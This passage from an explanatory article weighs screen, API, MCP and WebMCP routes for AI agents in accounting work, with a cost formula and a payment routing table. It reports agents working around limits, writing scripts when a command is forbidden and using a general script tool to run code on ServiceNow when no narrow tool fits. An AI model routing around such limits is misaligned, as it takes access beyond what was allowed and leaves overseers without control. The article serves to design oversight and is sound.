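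A program with a broad API key can also do damage faster. The faulty program in the earlier calculation took four hours to damage 7,200 records at 30 a minute. If an API accepts ten changes a second, a short script can damage the same number in 12 minutes, probably before anyone has looked at the first damaged record.

Bechard and colleagues argue for limiting what the agent's credential allows, because a list of permitted commands hardly restrains an agent in a terminal. In the runs they analysed, 97.3% of the agent's calls on ServiceNow used one ordinary program for sending web requests. Permitting that program opens up the entire API, and if it is forbidden, the agent just writes a small script instead. They recommend a service account with a restricted role, read-only credentials for work that only looks things up, and a proxy. The proxy is a small program that keeps the key hidden from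 the agent, passes on only permitted requests and logs them. Their own test set-up had no such proxy and left the key where the agent could read it. They also ran no attacks, so their advice is sensible but still needs testing.

### Routes between the screen and the API

The accessibility tree makes an agent's log easier to read but doesn't change what its login allows it to do. The evidence that the tree makes agents more successful is also weaker than it first appears. When Liu and colleagues tried Tactile with four agents, Claude Code's success rate rose from 33.3% to 43.8%. But the higher figure counts the best of three results for each task, including one from a run without Tactile, so it would be expected to rise even if the added software had no effect. Their best argument for the tree may be that readable button names help both blind users and agents, and a company buying accounting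 software can already ask for them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) goes further towards an API. A program called an MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the fields it accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the fields, and the server carries out the request, usually by calling the application's API. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024 and has since donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* (2026).

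The narrow tools that did so badly in Bechard and colleagues' comparison were publicly available MCP servers. The one for ServiceNow offered 83 tools, but gaps in the list ruled out 210 of the 330 tasks. Even on tasks the tools did cover, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 60.0%, compared with 78.8% from the terminal, partly because the tools accepted only some of the fields. The researchers treat these limits as defects, but an overseer may want to keep some of them. For example, the ERPNext server had no tool for deleting records, so the agent could not do the ten tasks that required a deletion, and many finance departments would be happy to keep that limit.

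A short list of tools limits what an agent can do only if none of the tools is too general. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent found no tool for the data it needed, so it used a tool that creates scripts and had ServiceNow's server run its code. It got the data, but the log was harder to interpret than the log of a direct request would have been.

WebMCP brings the same idea to websites. A site's developer registers functions that an agent in the user's browser can call, or adds a few attributes to an existing form. A customer's portal could, for example, offer "submit_invoice" with fields for the invoice number, amount and order number. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) describes an attribute that makes a form submit automatically. If the developer leaves it out, the agent fills in the form and the user approves the submission by pressing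 the button.

The tools work only while the page is open in a visible tab (PPC Land), so they suit work that somebody is watching rather than overnight runs. *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) explains that the browser translates between the page and the agent and can enforce security rules as it does so. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's notice of a public trial, describes a debugging feature that lists a page's tools and logs every call an agent makes. It also warns that agents remain open to malicious instructions, and that some sites may have to write functions twice, once for people and once for agents. The agent's version may then lack the checks in the form.

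Companies can't yet count on WebMCP. According to the notice, the trial was planned for Chrome versions 149 to 156, with a full release estimated for version 157. On 7 October 2026, Chrome for Developers (2026) still called it a "proposed web standard". Google and Microsoft are developing it through the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). According to minutes from W3C (2026), it was moving in June from an open community group to a formal working group. The consortium's architecture reviewers had not delivered their opinion by 20 August, according to later minutes from W3C (2026). Other browser makers are less keen. A participant in that review, quoted in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), summarised Mozilla's position as interested and watching, and the position of WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, as negative.

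### Which route for which step

The first question is COSO's, whether existing software could do the job without a bot or an agent. If it can't, the choice depends on how often the task comes up, how much money is at stake, whether someone can undo a mistake and whether a program can read the result back. It is worth deciding separately for each step:

1. If a mistake would be expensive and nobody could undo it, let the agent take the step only with a permission that rules out the worst mistakes. This usually means a narrow API. Without one, the agent prepares a draft and a person completes it.
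2. If someone can undo a mistake cheaply and a program can read the result back, use the cheaper route. For rare tasks that is normally the screen.
3. If someone can undo a mistake but no program can read the result back, use the screen, keep the pictures and have a person check a sample. When the volume outgrows the checking, ask the software's owner for an API.

The result should come from a record the agent didn't write, for example the database or the bank statement.

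For frequent tasks, a rough formula shows when an API connection is worth building:

*n × (s + e × L) > K*

Here n is the number of tasks a year, s is the saving in running costs per task, and K is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the connection. L is the loss from an unrecoverable mistake, and e is the share of tasks where the API would prevent one. The experiments give little reason to think that agents make fewer errors through an API, so the API would have to prevent these mistakes through limits, such as permissions that exclude any account not on file.

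Suppose the company pays 2,000 invoices a year, an API saves 3 euros each time, and its limits stop one wrong payment in 2,000, the size of invoice 7731:

*2,000 × (3 + 0.0005 × 18,400) = 24,400 euros a year*

That would pay for a modest connection. If mistakes cost only 20 euros to put right, the same calculation gives about 6,000 euros, nearly all of it from running costs. For changes of bank details, the benefit is only about 90 euros. There may be 30 a year, and e is close to zero because an API would record a fraudster's account number as accurately as a genuine one.

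The supplier payment then divides like this:

| Step | How often | If it goes wrong | Can a program read it back? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the bank details | 30 a year | Reversible until the next payment | Yes | Agent fills in the form; a person phones the supplier, then saves |
| Pay the invoice | 2,000 a year | A fraudster won't return the money | Yes | Narrow API, only to accounts on file |
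| Email the supplier | 2,000 a year | A correction usually suffices | Only the text sent | Fixed template, filled in from the payment record |

Northgate Paper's new account is therefore not "on file" for the agent until somebody has made that phone call. If the accounting software offers only a key with full access, the company can put a proxy between the agent and the software. Otherwise, the agent can enter the payment on the screen under its own restricted login and leave Keller to click "Pay". This is slower, but Keller has to look at only one page per payment.

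Whether the agent makes a payment through the API or the screen, a program should compare the approvals with the next morning's bank statement, which identifies the account that received the money. The API's reply shows only that the accounting software accepted the payment.
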